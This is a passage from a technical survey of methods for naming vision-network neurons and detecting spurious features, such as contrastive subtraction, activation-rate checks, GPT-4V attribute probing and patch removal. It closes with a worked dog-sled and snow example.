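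Suppose CLIP represented an image with only two numbers, one for cartons and one for cats. A photograph of a cat in a carton is p = (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph of a cat alone is n = (0, 1). Without the subtraction, "cat" scores higher than "carton", by 0.8 to 0.6. With γ = 0.5, v is (0.6, 0.4) and "carton" scores higher. With γ = 1, v is (0.6, 0), so the cat component is gone.

Bouanani and colleagues measured the effect by generating pictures from each chosen name and dividing the neuron's average activation for those pictures by its highest activation for any photograph. The table gives the results for 200 units in a late layer of a ResNet-50. Their method extends SemanticLens, and CLIP-Dissect is another older method.

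| Method | Names from a fixed list | With names proposed from activating photographs | With names proposed from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1% | 36.4% | 38.9% |
| SemanticLens | 28.2% | 32.4% | 34.1% |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 34.4% | 39.1% | 41.2% |

Most of the benefit came from proposing names at all, and the pairs added about two points. The subtraction added six to seven points over SemanticLens. On real photographs, the correlation between the names and the activations improved much less, and a method that fits the neuron's whole range of activations did best.

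Other methods named one sparse autoencoder feature "spider" or "garden spider", while the subtraction gave "spider web". One of the feature's top activating images shows a web without a spider, which supports the name "spider web". The subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that detects elephants, the counterparts were other animals in similar surroundings. Full subtraction removed what elephants share with other animals and gave the name "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5, the name was "African elephant".

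Bouanani and colleagues also applied the method to 64 features of a network for skin lesions. Full subtraction did badly there because the photographs look so alike. The average similarity between activating and contrasting images was 0.96. For a pair with that similarity, full subtraction leaves a list of length √(1 − 0.96²), or 0.28, so small differences between the images dominate the result. With γ = 0.5 and names proposed from pairs, the correlation with the activations was 0.253, compared with 0.200 for SemanticLens and 0.229 for CLIP-Dissect. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.02, so the lead over CLIP-Dissect is small.

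For one of these features, several methods selected the name "trichoscopic close-up", a way of photographing hair and scalp. The contrasting images used the same technique, so it cannot explain the difference in activation, and the subtraction gave "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. No dermatologist checked the names, but for a melanoma classifier the first would suggest a spurious feature and the second a possible medical sign.

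### Discarding names that fail a test

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, argue that some neurons have no clear function and that any name for them would mislead. They first divide a neuron's 99th-percentile activation across the photographs by its median activation. A ratio above 10 means the neuron responds much more strongly to a few photographs than to most, and for these neurons they keep the 20 photographs that activate the neuron most.

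The method crops each photograph to the region where the neuron is most active and sorts the crops into groups of similar images, so a neuron that responds to several kinds of image can get several names. For each group, CLIP picks the two best-fitting names from a fixed list. A generator then draws pictures from each name, and the activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of photographs do. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 98 per cent and "small round beards" had 26 per cent, although both names came from strongly activating photographs.

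For a ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' method had an average activation rate of 86.29 per cent, compared with 57.91 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. But they calculated their average after discarding every name with a below-average rate, which raises the average without improving any name. Without this step the method scored 72.87 per cent, which is a fairer comparison. Part of the remaining lead may come from setting aside neurons that are hard to name.

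Discarding bad names is still useful if the neuron then counts as unexplained. But the test checks only whether a name's pictures activate the neuron. If the generator draws cats in cartons for the word "cat", that name can pass even if the neuron doesn't respond to cats without cartons.

### Does the named thing belong to the class?

A language model asked whether the named thing is part of the class object may base its answer on what usually appears with the class. In an example from *Black Sheep in the Herd* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a language model asked to describe a mountain bike listed wheels and a handle, but also trees and a road. In one existing method that uses such lists, 6.06 per cent of the attributes were spurious. Telling the language model to describe only the object reduced the share to 5.76 per cent.

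The Spurious Attribute Probing method uses GPT-4V, a model that can process photographs, to separate core attributes from the rest. GPT-4V lists everything visible in photographs of the class, decides whether each one is part of the object, and describes the object in detail.

A second stage estimates which of the other attributes matter for classification. CLIP scores how well each photograph matches every attribute, and a new layer learns weights that predict the class from these scores. An attribute outside the object counts as spurious if it has a higher weight than the class's lowest-weighted core attribute. Suppose the weights for "mountain bike" are 0.9 for wheels, 0.6 for handlebars, 0.3 for pedals, 0.5 for a road and 0.1 for clouds. The lowest core weight is 0.3, so the road is spurious and the clouds count as a coincidence.

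This rule is close to Neuhaus and colleagues' use of "spurious", which requires the classifier to have picked up the feature. However, the weights belong to the new layer. They show that roads help to predict "mountain bike" from CLIP's scores, but another classifier may give roads more or less weight.

Tian and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on test photographs that lack the spurious attributes. One adapted version of CLIP correctly classified 72.5 per cent of the ImageNet test photographs, but only 63.1 per cent of those without the attributes. After extra training to tell each class from pictures of its spurious attributes, such as vehicles from streetlights, its accuracy rose to 73.8 per cent on the ImageNet test photographs and 68.6 per cent on those without the attributes. The larger gain on photographs without the attributes suggests that the classifier had relied on the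 attributes, although these photographs may also be harder in other ways.

*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) adds an expert-written definition of each class. GPT-4o receives this definition, the image and a map of the regions that raised the class score, and assesses whether each region is relevant. A further step turns each assessment into a yes or no. In one example, the classifier had learned to use a hospital tag in the corner of a knee radiograph. A written definition can resolve cases that the class name leaves unclear, such as whether a water jet is part of a fireboat. The answer still depends on GPT-4o recognising what each region shows.

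### Judging by location, without a name

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, avoid naming altogether. A vision transformer cuts a photograph into patches, here 196, and represents each as a token. Because it can process any number of tokens, Kang and colleagues can remove a patch without painting over it. They remove one patch at a time and record how much the network's confidence in the correct class falls. They then divide the largest fall for a patch outside the object's box by the largest fall for a patch inside it.

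If removing one patch of background lowers the confidence from 90 to 84 per cent, and removing one patch of the object lowers it to 75, the ratio is 6/15, or 0.4. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. Kang and colleagues calculated this ratio for three transformers with the same design but different training. For photographs that all three classified correctly, it averaged 0.64 for the model with ordinary labelled training, and 0.35 and 0.68 for the two whose training began without labels.

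"Space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest averages for every network, between 2.56 and 4.99. This fits the earlier findings of the crowd workers for "space bar" and of Neuhaus and colleagues for "puck". The ratio also revealed photographs in which the network relied on a watermark.

A box is only a rough substitute for judging what belongs to the class. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the box covers only a few plants, so the rest of the crop counts as background. A box around a dog sled, however, includes the snow between the dogs. Outlining the object exactly usually changed the ratio by less than 0.05, but the change was larger for diagonal or sparse objects.

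Removing one patch at a time can also miss a cue that covers much of the picture. If snow fills 100 patches, removing one leaves 99, and the confidence may hardly change. The method should therefore be better at finding small cues, such as watermarks, than widespread ones, such as snow.

### From the name "snow" to a verdict on "dog sled"

Suppose a last-layer neuron responds only to snow and has a positive weight for "dog sled". A naming method might get these invented results:

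| Prompt | What the generator draws | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| "snow" | Snowfields and close-ups of snowflakes | 3.6 |
| "dog sled" | Dogs pulling a sled over snow | 4.1 |
| "dog sled on sand" | Dogs pulling a sled over sand | 0.2 |

LINE would rank "dog sled" above "snow" because the generator adds snow to every sled, and a judge would then label the neuron as core. Of the prompts, only the third reveals the mistake, and a search would include it only by luck or if someone already suspected the snow. Contrasting photographs could also reveal it, if the dataset contains sleds on bare ground. The language model should not receive the class name at this stage, because it might then name sleds or huskies without using the images.

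If a neuron is named "snow", the next step is to decide whether snow is part of a dog sled. It isn't, but a language model might answer yes because sleds need snow. The wording of the question therefore matters, as it did in the first trials for Salient ImageNet. With a vaguer name, such as "winter sports", the answer would be unclear. For a neuron that detects the dogs, someone would first have to decide whether "dog sled" includes them.

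Labelling the snow "spurious" doesn't yet show that it is harmful. Showing that requires photographs of snow without a sled, like those Neuhaus and colleagues collected for other features. If a generator makes the pictures, someone has to check that they don't contain a sled.

If the network predicts "dog sled" for only 3 of 100 empty snowfields and "alp" for most of the others, snow may still raise the "dog sled" score but raise the "alp" score more. It therefore helps to record the class score as well as the prediction, and to add photographs in which "alp" is a less likely answer. For example, if the network predicts "dog sled" for 60 of 100 photographs of dogs in snow but only 10 of 100 similar photographs of dogs on grass, the snow probably accounts for most of the difference.

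Even this result concerns the snow in the picture rather than the neuron. To connect the two, one can set the neuron's activation to zero and recalculate the class scores. Ji and colleagues did this with a neuron that responds to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mainly for cat classes. In the snow example, if the neuron's activation is 4 and its weight for "dog sled" is 0.5, setting the activation to zero lowers the dog sled score by 2. If the network still predicts "dog sled" for the dogs in snow, the snow may also be affecting the score through other neurons.
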